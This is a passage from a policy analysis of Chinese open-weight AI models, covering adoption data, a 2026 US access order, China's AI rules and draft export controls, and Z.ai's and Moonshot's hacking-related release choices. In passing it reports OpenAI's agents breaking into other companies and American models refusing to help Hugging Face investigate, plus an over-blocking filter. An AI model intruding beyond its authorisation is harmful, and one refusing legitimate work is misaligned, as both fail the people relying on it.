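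The daily figures suggest that Z.ai's traffic rose more because of its new model, GLM-5.2, than because of the order. On the first three days without Fable 5, before GLM-5.2 reached OpenRouter, traffic to Z.ai's older GLM-5.1 was below its usual 63 billion tokens a day. (That usual level also means Z.ai's share in early June was over 1 per cent, so the zeros in the table are wrong.) Two of the three days fell on a weekend, but the Monday was below average as well. Z.ai's traffic then rose to 262 billion tokens on 16 June, when the company published GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion the day after. The order could still have added to GLM-5.2's success, because few developers would have considered GLM-5.1 a substitute for Fable 5 and some may have been waiting for something better. These numbers don't show how much the order added.

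Anthropic's loss also looks smaller when compared with its usage before Fable 5 launched. The model had been on sale for only three days, and its launch had raised the company's share. Anthropic's models handled about 4.6 trillion tokens on OpenRouter in the week before the launch and 5.6 trillion in the last full week of the ban.

The growth in Chinese models continued after Fable 5 came back, whereas some of it should have reversed if the order had caused most of it. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a similar gateway for its customers. It reported that open-weight models' share of spending there more than doubled in July, to 8.6 per cent, and that Moonshot and Z.ai accounted for over 90 per cent of the increase. Moonshot released Kimi K3 that month. The order may still have had a lasting effect, because customers who moved to GLM-5.2 in June may have stayed with it.

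OpenRouter could settle much of the question with its own records. It could compare accounts that used Fable 5 before 12 June with accounts that used only Anthropic's older models, and see which group moved further towards Chinese models.

### How widely companies use Chinese models

Chinese models were popular well before the order. According to The News, the commission that advises Congress on China reported in March 2026 that these models dominated worldwide usage rankings because they cost less. Gordon notes that Chinese companies made the four most-used models on OpenRouter in the week before his article.

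Download figures are higher still but harder to interpret. The House committees that investigated Chinese models put those models' share of downloads from the leading repository at 41 per cent over a year, according to Bot Mutiny. Alibaba's Qwen models had more than 3 billion downloads in six months, compared with 418 million for Google's open models and 227 million for Meta's. Those figures come from a Hugging Face report, as relayed by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Zhang 2026, *Alibaba’s open-source AI model Qwen overtakes Meta, Google to claim top spot*). The Qwen team counts more than 300,000 models derived from Qwen.

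Download counts do not measure how many people use a model, because automated systems may fetch the same file many times and a single copy can serve a whole company. Repositories also carry only open models, so the Chinese share of downloads rises when a developer switches from Meta's Llama to Qwen, even though that developer has not left a closed American model.

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of scientific papers, found that recent growth in the use of open-weight models was concentrated in Chinese ones, especially Qwen. Chinese researchers were much more likely to choose open-weight models, even after the study accounted for date and field. Part of the growth in Chinese models may therefore come from people who never had easy access to American ones, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its models in China.

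The shift looks smaller in spending data. Ramp handles expenses for companies, and among its customers that pay for AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open and Chinese models rose from 4.5 per cent in January to 6.1 per cent in July, according to Fortune (2026). Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 29 per cent of tokens on Vercel's gateway in June, up from 11 per cent in April, but took less than 4 per cent of spending. Anthropic took 61 per cent of spending on 32 per cent of tokens, so customers paid roughly 14 times as much for an average Anthropic token as for an open-weight one. Companies evidently give the cheaper models a lot of routine work but still pay for a leader's model where quality matters.

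Spending also misses companies that run the weights themselves, including two of the three that the House committees examined.

### Why Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere chose them

The House investigation offers the best evidence on motives, because the companies had to explain their choices. Airbnb uses customised Qwen models to run an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise around 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the main model in its Cursor programming tool, on a base model from Moonshot. Customers learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers.

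The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China attribute this adoption to "cost, customization, and near-frontier performance". They say America lacks an open-weight model that competes on price and performance. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese models. The committees' chairmen had already conceded much of this in a July letter to DoorDash, published in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

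The timing supports their explanation. The committees wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere in April, according to Prokerala, so neither company can have started using Chinese models because of the June order. Coinbase and Shopify likewise said they adopted Chinese models to cut costs while adding features, Kitson (2026) reports in *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge*. The price gap is large enough to explain such choices. Gordon gives prices per million output tokens of $3.48 for DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 for Fable 5.

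### When safeguards send users elsewhere

Hugging Face had a different reason for using a foreign model. In July 2026 it used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and Hall says American models had refused to help. Baptista and Chen confirm that the company said it had used GLM-5.2, but they do not mention the refusals, so that claim rests on Hall's account. If Hall is right, this is a clear case of displacement, but no law required the refusals, because the American companies had chosen where to set their filters.

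Some individual users also say that filters put them off. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models on their own computers, found members who called the safeguards on closed models "paternalistic". Forum members have already chosen open models, so their views are weak evidence of how many others will follow. Even so, most thought open models were less capable, and many still used closed ones for efficiency.

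A government can also push users to foreign models indirectly. Fable 5's new filter, which blocks harmless requests more often, was part of Anthropic's response to the June order. A security researcher whose work is interrupted by the filter every day has more reason to download GLM-5.2 than one who lost access to Fable 5 for 18 days. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which reduces the effect because the user still gets an answer.

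### Disclosure duties and limits on access

Disclosure laws give customers little reason to switch to a foreign model, because they don't change the model customers receive, though they could raise its price. On the high estimate given earlier, compliance would cost a company with $500 million in revenue about 0.2 per cent of that revenue. If Anthropic's costs were the same share of its revenue and it passed them on, the price of a million output tokens from Fable 5 would rise from $50 to $50.10. If fifty states each passed such a law and none of the compliance work overlapped, the price would be about $55. Customers who already pay 14 times DeepSeek's price are unlikely to leave over an extra ten cents, and few would leave over an extra five dollars.

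California's disclosure law has been in force since January 2026, and Chinese models have gained ground quickly since then. Critics could argue that the work the law requires has slowed American releases or made American companies more cautious about what their models will do. To show that the law drove users to foreign models, they would need evidence that it delayed a release or changed a product and that customers left as a result, which none of the adoption figures provide.

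Outright limits on access are different because customers who lose a model have to replace it. The June 2026 order was a mild test because it lasted less than three weeks and covered two new models, while Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 remained available. If it had covered every leading American model, foreign customers would have had few strong alternatives outside China.

A longer order would probably also do more lasting damage. DoorDash estimated that replacing one embedded Chinese model would take six months, but it told the House committees that it could replace most of the others almost immediately. If American models are similar, an 18-day order moves only the work that is easy to switch, and that work can return just as easily. A six-month order could also push out embedded uses, and those customers would need another six months to switch back.

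The threat of another order may matter more than the order that ended. A foreign company that lost access on a Friday evening has good reason to keep a downloaded model ready, even if it keeps paying Anthropic. Holding a model back before release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is less disruptive because nobody has built a product on it yet. Governments that expect to restrict models can reduce the number of users who switch to foreign ones by acting before launch and publishing the conditions for release.

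## What binds Chinese frontier developers

Customers who switch from an American model to a Chinese one are still using a model from a regulated developer. A company in China must get state clearance before offering a chatbot to the public, which no American law requires. But Chinese regulators mainly check the content that a service produces for people in China. No binding Chinese rule requires developers to test whether their models could help someone build a weapon. The export controls the government proposed in October 2026 would automatically license the export of most new model weights.

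### Clearance before a chatbot can launch

The main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, issued them with six other agencies in July 2023, and they took effect that August. Before launching a service that could influence public opinion, which in practice means almost any general chatbot, a company must assess its security and file it with the regulator. Officials test the service themselves and can send it back. By the end of March 2025, 346 services had completed the process.

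After launch, the provider is responsible for what its service produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the output, retrain the model to prevent a repeat, and report the matter. If a user breaks the law, the provider must warn the user or restrict or suspend the account, and keep records. Regulators can also require the provider to explain its training data and algorithm.

A 2024 document from the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, explains how to carry out the assessment. It lists 31 risks. Eight are breaches of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state, and nine are kinds of discrimination. The others cover commercial misconduct, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields. A company needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the sampled answers must be acceptable. It also needs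 at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse 95 per cent of those it is asked. The document became a national standard in 2025. It is formally a recommendation, but regulators use it to judge filings.

The 2024 version also asked providers to pay attention to the risk that models might deceive people, copy themselves, or help with malware or biological or chemical weapons, but it set no test for any of these. The government can make every chatbot company pass a 500-question refusal test, so it could also require a test of help with pathogens. The missing tests probably reflect its priorities more than a lack of power.

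The measures apply only to services offered to the public in China, and they expressly exclude companies and research institutes that develop the technology without offering it to the public there. Moonshot has to file its Kimi chatbot because people in China use it, but uploading Kimi's weights to a foreign website is not a service to the Chinese public. Someone in Manchester who downloads the weights gets none of the filters or monitoring that Chinese regulators examined. If a second Chinese company builds a public chatbot on the same weights, it must file its own service. Chinese law therefore puts most duties on whoever runs a service, much as American supporters of hosting rules want to do.

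### Labels, networks and the national framework

The table shows the other main texts and whether they bind developers.

| Text | Date | Binding? | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | In force August 2023 | Yes | Content and security of public services |
| Labelling measures | In force September 2025 | Yes | Marks on AI-generated content |
| Incident-reporting measures | In force November 2025 | Yes | Serious network-security incidents |
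| Amended Cybersecurity Law | In force January 2026 | Yes, but its AI article sets no duties for developers | Network security, with support for AI research and oversight |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | Published September 2025 | No | Misuse, loss of control and many other risks |
| Draft export catalogue | Published October 2026 | Interim registration only | Transfers of listed technology abroad |

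The labelling rules require services to put visible labels on AI-generated text, images, audio and video that could mislead people, and to record the content's origin in the file's metadata. Social media platforms must check for these marks and warn users about content that appears to be AI-generated. The rules address deception but not hacking, and a person who runs downloaded weights abroad can leave the labels off.

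China's legislature added the first article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and computing infrastructure, improving ethical rules, and strengthening risk assessment and supervision. Regulators may build on it later. The same amendments raised the maximum fine for the most serious failures of network security and content control to 10 million yuan, about $1.4 million.

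Chinese officials recognise the dangers that Western frontier laws address. Version 2.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework, written by TC260 and the national computer emergency response centre, covers the loss of human control and help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. It also warns that publishing a model can spread its flaws to other products and make it easier for criminals to train malicious models. Its recommendations include keeping data from the most dangerous fields out of training and making sure that people can shut a system down. It proposes grading risks by how people use a system, how capable the system is, and how widely it has spread. No law requires developers to follow the framework.

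China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. The plan prepares officials to respond but gives developers no new duties. China also has no general AI law. Scholars at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have drafted a model law, but Cheung and Wang note that neither the legislature nor the cabinet asked for it.

### The July meetings and the idea of tiers

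In July 2026 Reuters reported that Chinese authorities had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). According to OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, the Commerce Ministry led the talks and wanted to stop Western buyers from acquiring China's advanced technology and star start-ups. It asked about limiting transfers of training data abroad and foreign downloads of model weights. Foreign customers would still have been able to use the models as a service.

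According to Cheung and Wang, officials also raised the idea of treating the leak or theft of AI technology as an offence under the National Security Law. All these ideas are about losing technology to rivals. A limit on foreign downloads would also have reduced misuse, but only by ending publication altogether, because anyone in China who downloaded a model could post it abroad.

Chinese scholars have proposed something more graduated. In May, at a roundtable convened by the intellectual property court of the Supreme People's Court, Chen Bing of Nankai University suggested three tiers:

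- ordinary open-source technology, which developers would only have to file with regulators;
- strategic and frontier technology, which would face real export controls and a security assessment;
- core technology that affects national security, which developers would in principle not publish, or would open only within strict limits.

Gu Lingyun, a scholar in Beijing, told the same meeting that once a model is published, neither the developer nor the regulator can see where modified copies go. Huang Li's proposed list of models that nobody may publish would fit Chen's top tier. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the tiered approach to a general audience, which suggests some official sympathy. Chen's scheme is not yet part of any regulation.

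### The October draft

On 16 October the Commerce Ministry and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Twenty-three concern AI, including models, agents and computing clusters, and the others concern solar power and biomedicine. In answers carried by ifeng, a Commerce Ministry spokesperson said the draft would ban exports of AI-driven technology for generating and mutating malicious code, and restrict exports of AI-assisted technology for finding software flaws. The stated reason was that criminals or other hostile groups could use such tools against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems.

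According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), China's draft export controls would also ban exports of the core technology of models trained on key sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or core government work. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) discusses the general models that foreign developers actually download.

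The public comment period closed on 15 November, and the bans and licences take effect only when the ministries issue a final catalogue. Since the day of publication, however, companies have had to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or come under foreign control. Each company decides for itself whether its technology is on the list.

DeepSeek and MiniMax were the first companies reported to have completed this registration. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) calls it state approval. The Chinese wording in Yicai's *DeepSeek、MiniMax已完成开源和海外授权使用* (2026) is weaker, saying that the companies completed the registration procedure and then went ahead with open-source releases and overseas licensing. The ministry says registration helps it understand demand for exports and guard against risks, and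 it has not described any power to refuse a registration.

### Whether the draft would reach published weights

The draft would cover some new weights but would seldom stop a company from publishing them. The table shows how the ministry's explanation treats different cases.

| Case | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Weights or methods already public | Outside the controls |
| Foreign use through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
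| New open-source release of restricted technology | Automatic licence |
| Restricted model on the developer's own cloud abroad | Automatic licence or similar |
| Restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Licence required |
| Technology in the banned category | No export |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 fall in the first row because both were public before October. A successor with restricted hacking abilities would fall in the third row. The ministry says automatic licensing would essentially let a company export as soon as it declares the release, so the licence works more like a notice than a permit. Once the weights are online, they count as public technology and the controls no longer apply.

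A Chinese company would need an ordinary licence to install a restricted model on one foreign bank's servers, but only an automatic licence to publish the same model to the whole world, including criminals. This difference makes some sense if the aim is to monitor private transfers of valuable technology without damaging the open-source business, but little sense as a measure against misuse.

The ban on malware technology could be stricter, because a company can't get a licence for anything in the banned category. Its effect depends on how broadly the ministry defines malware technology. Any strong coding model can write malicious code after someone removes its refusals, so a broad definition would ban the publication of most leading Chinese models. That would contradict the ministry's promise that the great majority of AI technology will stay freely exportable. A narrow definition would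 cover only tools or models built specifically for malware, which commercial developers seldom publish.

The ministry says the catalogue does not cover products made with a listed technology, but a file of model weights could be either the technology or a product of it, so it is unclear whether weights are covered. The ministry also says that most items have precise technical limits. If one of those limits were a score on a hacking test, the catalogue could become the first Chinese rule to tie a legal duty to a model's dangerous abilities. When it explained the draft, the ministry mentioned no AI item about biological weapons. The ban on exporting pathogen technology is in the biomedical part.

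Z.ai could probably keep offering to scan foreign open-source projects for flaws, because the developers would be using a service and the technology would stay in China.

### Chinese, Californian and European duties compared

For this comparison, the European column describes models with systemic risk, and the Californian one describes frontier developers.

| Duty | China | California (SB 53) | EU (AI Act) |
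|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Not required | Large developers must publish and follow one | Must assess and reduce systemic risks; the voluntary code asks for a written framework |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Content tests for public services | Large developers must assess catastrophic risks and disclose the results | Required, including simulated attacks |
| Incident reports | Serious network incidents, within four hours for most operators | Critical safety incidents, within 15 days | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
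| Weight security | General network-security duties | Large developers must explain how they protect unreleased weights | Required |
| Whistleblower protection | General protection for people who report network offences | Protection for safety staff; anonymous channel at large developers | EU whistleblower law covers breaches of the Act |
| Maximum penalty | 10 million yuan for the gravest failures; suspension of the service | $1 million per violation, large developers only | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |
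| Control over publishing weights | Registration of listed technology; automatic licence proposed | None | No permission needed, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |

China has the strictest rules of the three before a public launch, since neither California nor the EU makes a company wait for an official to accept a chatbot. It also requires the fastest incident reports, but those cover damage to networks and data. If a Chinese developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did in July, the clearest duty to report would fall on the victim. California's law, by contrast, requires developers to report certain incidents in which they lose control of a model.

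The largest gaps are in the first two rows. A Chinese developer doesn't have to decide in advance what level of hacking or biological ability would make it hold a model back, or look for such abilities, so outsiders can't hold it to a published standard. An employee who thought a model too dangerous to release would also have less legal protection than one in California, because the Chinese provisions protect people who report offences, and releasing the model might not be an offence.

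In practice, the Western duties in the table bind these companies less than they appear to. On published figures, Z.ai and Alibaba fall below California's compute threshold, and only the EU's lower threshold plausibly covers them. So when Chinese law doesn't impose a duty on them, usually no Western law does either.

Ten million yuan would be about 1.3 per cent of Z.ai's 2025 revenue, which is painful but affordable. Suspension is a more serious threat because it would cut the company off from customers at home. Chinese regulators can also pressure companies informally, through meetings like those in July. A company that depends on official goodwill may obey a request that isn't in any statute, so the government probably has more influence than the table shows, although the public can know no more than the table shows about how that influence is used.

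### Two weeks at Z.ai

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, though it had no known legal duty to do so. Axios reports that the company had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments.

The controls that Z.ai strengthened during the delay did little after publication. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights, and Anthropic's researchers found the published model's safeguards weak. Outsiders benefited mainly from the warning. In the earlier calculation with 1,000 flaws, defenders who halve the number every two months would fix about 150 in two weeks. If halving takes the average 159 days, they would fix about 60. Both figures assume that defenders knew which flaws to fix, but Z.ai was keeping most of its findings secret until software makers could respond.

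A 2021 Chinese regulation forbids anyone who finds an undisclosed flaw in a network product from sharing details of it with any foreign organisation other than the product's maker. Z.ai can therefore tell a foreign software company about flaws in that company's products, but it can't share its full list of undisclosed flaws with a foreign government or a general defensive programme like Project Glasswing.

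The delay shows that Z.ai was willing to change a release because of a model's hacking ability. But it had not published a test score that would trigger a delay, or a condition the model had to meet before release. Its engineers may have needed the two weeks, or that may have been the longest delay its managers would accept.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to reduce hacking ability in the model itself. When it introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, it said it had removed hacking-related data from the training material and the reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping general programming. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

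Moonshot compared the filtered model with a similar version trained without these measures. On its internal test of finding and exploiting flaws, the filtered model scored 81.0 per cent and the unfiltered one 90.5 per cent, so the filtered model failed twice as often. But it still did better than its predecessor, so its weights are more useful to attackers than the earlier model's.

A difference of this size may not stop a patient attacker. If each attempt were independent and every task equally hard, trying twice with the filtered model would succeed

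1 − (1 − 0.81)² ≈ 96 per cent

of the time, more than one attempt with the unfiltered version. In reality, some tasks are probably beyond the filtered model however often it tries, so repetition would recover only part of the difference. A harder test would show more, because a score of 90.5 per cent leaves little room above it.

Someone could also undo the filtering by training the missing skill back in, but this requires suitable data and some expertise. Removing trained refusals is easier because the model already has the ability they block.

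Moonshot's stated aim refers to "the absolute frontier", which presumably includes closed American models. If so, Moonshot can publish anything weaker than the best model an American company has announced, and each advance by a leader raises the limit. The policy would stop Moonshot from being the first to make a new hacking ability available, but not from spreading one that a leader has developed and withheld. Project Glasswing depended on followers not spreading such abilities.

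Moonshot announced these measures eight days after the Commerce Ministry published its draft, but it can't have trained two versions of such a large model in that time. The official meetings in July, or the bad publicity since then about open models and hacking, are more likely to have influenced the company than the draft.

### Promises and grades

Chinese developers have made broader commitments on paper. In May 2024 Z.ai was one of 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework by February 2025, setting out the risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do if they couldn't reduce them. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, signed commitments organised by a Chinese industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models with simulated attacks,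 protect their systems and be more open about risks.

By the end of 2025, none of the leading Chinese developers had published a safety framework. The Shanghai AI Laboratory had written a detailed one with Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, but the laboratory is a research institute that doesn't compete at the frontier. DeepSeek released the weights of its V3.2 model that year without publishing any safety test results. It may have run tests privately, but people outside the company can't learn about risks from results they haven't seen.

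In its AI Safety Index of December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns for stricter control of AI, gave the Chinese companies Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba grades in the D range. Meta and xAI were in the same range, and no company did better than a C+. The institute had acknowledged in an earlier edition that its method puts Chinese companies at a disadvantage because it rewards published corporate policies, which are less customary in China, where the state does more of the regulating. That is a fair defence of a low grade for transparency, but a weaker one for the lack of tests for biological or hacking risks, since the state doesn't require those tests either.

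Company practice makes up for only a small part of the missing duties. Z.ai gave the world a short warning, and Moonshot made one model somewhat worse at hacking than it could have been. Both steps were about hacking, and neither company has announced a comparable step for biology, where GLM-5.2 refused none of SaferAI's tasks, or for agents that escape control inside the company. The two companies also used different methods, so their steps don't set a common standard. A third developer can undo the benefit. The main model in the South Korean bank attacks came from DeepSeek, which had publicly taken no similar step.

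### Two readings of Beijing's intentions

On one reading, Beijing has decided to keep its models open and is making only minor adjustments. As Yuyuan Tantian pointed out, the ministry spent more of its October explanation on what the draft leaves out than on what it covers. The ministry also promised extra help for technology exports between members of the World AI Cooperation Organization. The draft does not include the July idea of limiting foreign downloads. *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026) concludes that Beijing wants to keep control over how the technology leaves the country without stopping its spread.

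Open weights also serve the state's idea of security. Cheung and Wang explain that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run published weights offline on classified data, and that no supplier can cut them off. A closed domestic model would also keep the data in China, but it would make those users depend on one company.

The other reading is that the government is building the ability to stop technology exports. Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear it can cut them off, though it is not doing so now. Registration shows the ministry who is sending which technology abroad. The ministry can also replace an automatic licence with an ordinary one by changing the catalogue, which it intends to keep adjusting as technology develops.

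In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) thinks Beijing hasn't decided whether to do so. In his July speech, Xi put openness first, but his second point was that AI must remain secure and controllable. The 2023 measures likewise commit the state to emphasizing development and security equally. On the Trivium China Podcast, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium similarly describes officials balancing the competitiveness of Chinese models against security risk and controllability.

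Webster also observes that the Chinese government could have stopped any of these releases, by law or otherwise. It evidently did not consider publishing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 an unacceptable risk. He doubts that fear of dissidents using the models will change its mind, because the strongest models need expensive hardware and the state already watches the platforms dissidents would need to reach people. He finds it more plausible that hacking against Chinese interests will change its mind.

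Webster's account fits the evidence best. The draft is too permissive for a government that has decided to close its models, but the July meetings make little sense if it has ruled that out. Two developments could push the government toward closing them. An attack on Chinese banks like the one in South Korea would make malware, which already concerns the ministry, a domestic problem. If Chinese companies took the lead, each model they published would give rivals something they couldn't build themselves, which was the worry behind the July meetings.

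The final catalogue should give an early sign of how strictly Beijing plans to control open-source releases. If it keeps automatic licences for them, Chinese developers will probably keep releasing weights within months of the leaders' models. If it replaces those licences with a security assessment for the strongest models, as Chen proposed, officials would have their first routine opportunity to ask what a model can do before anyone can download it.
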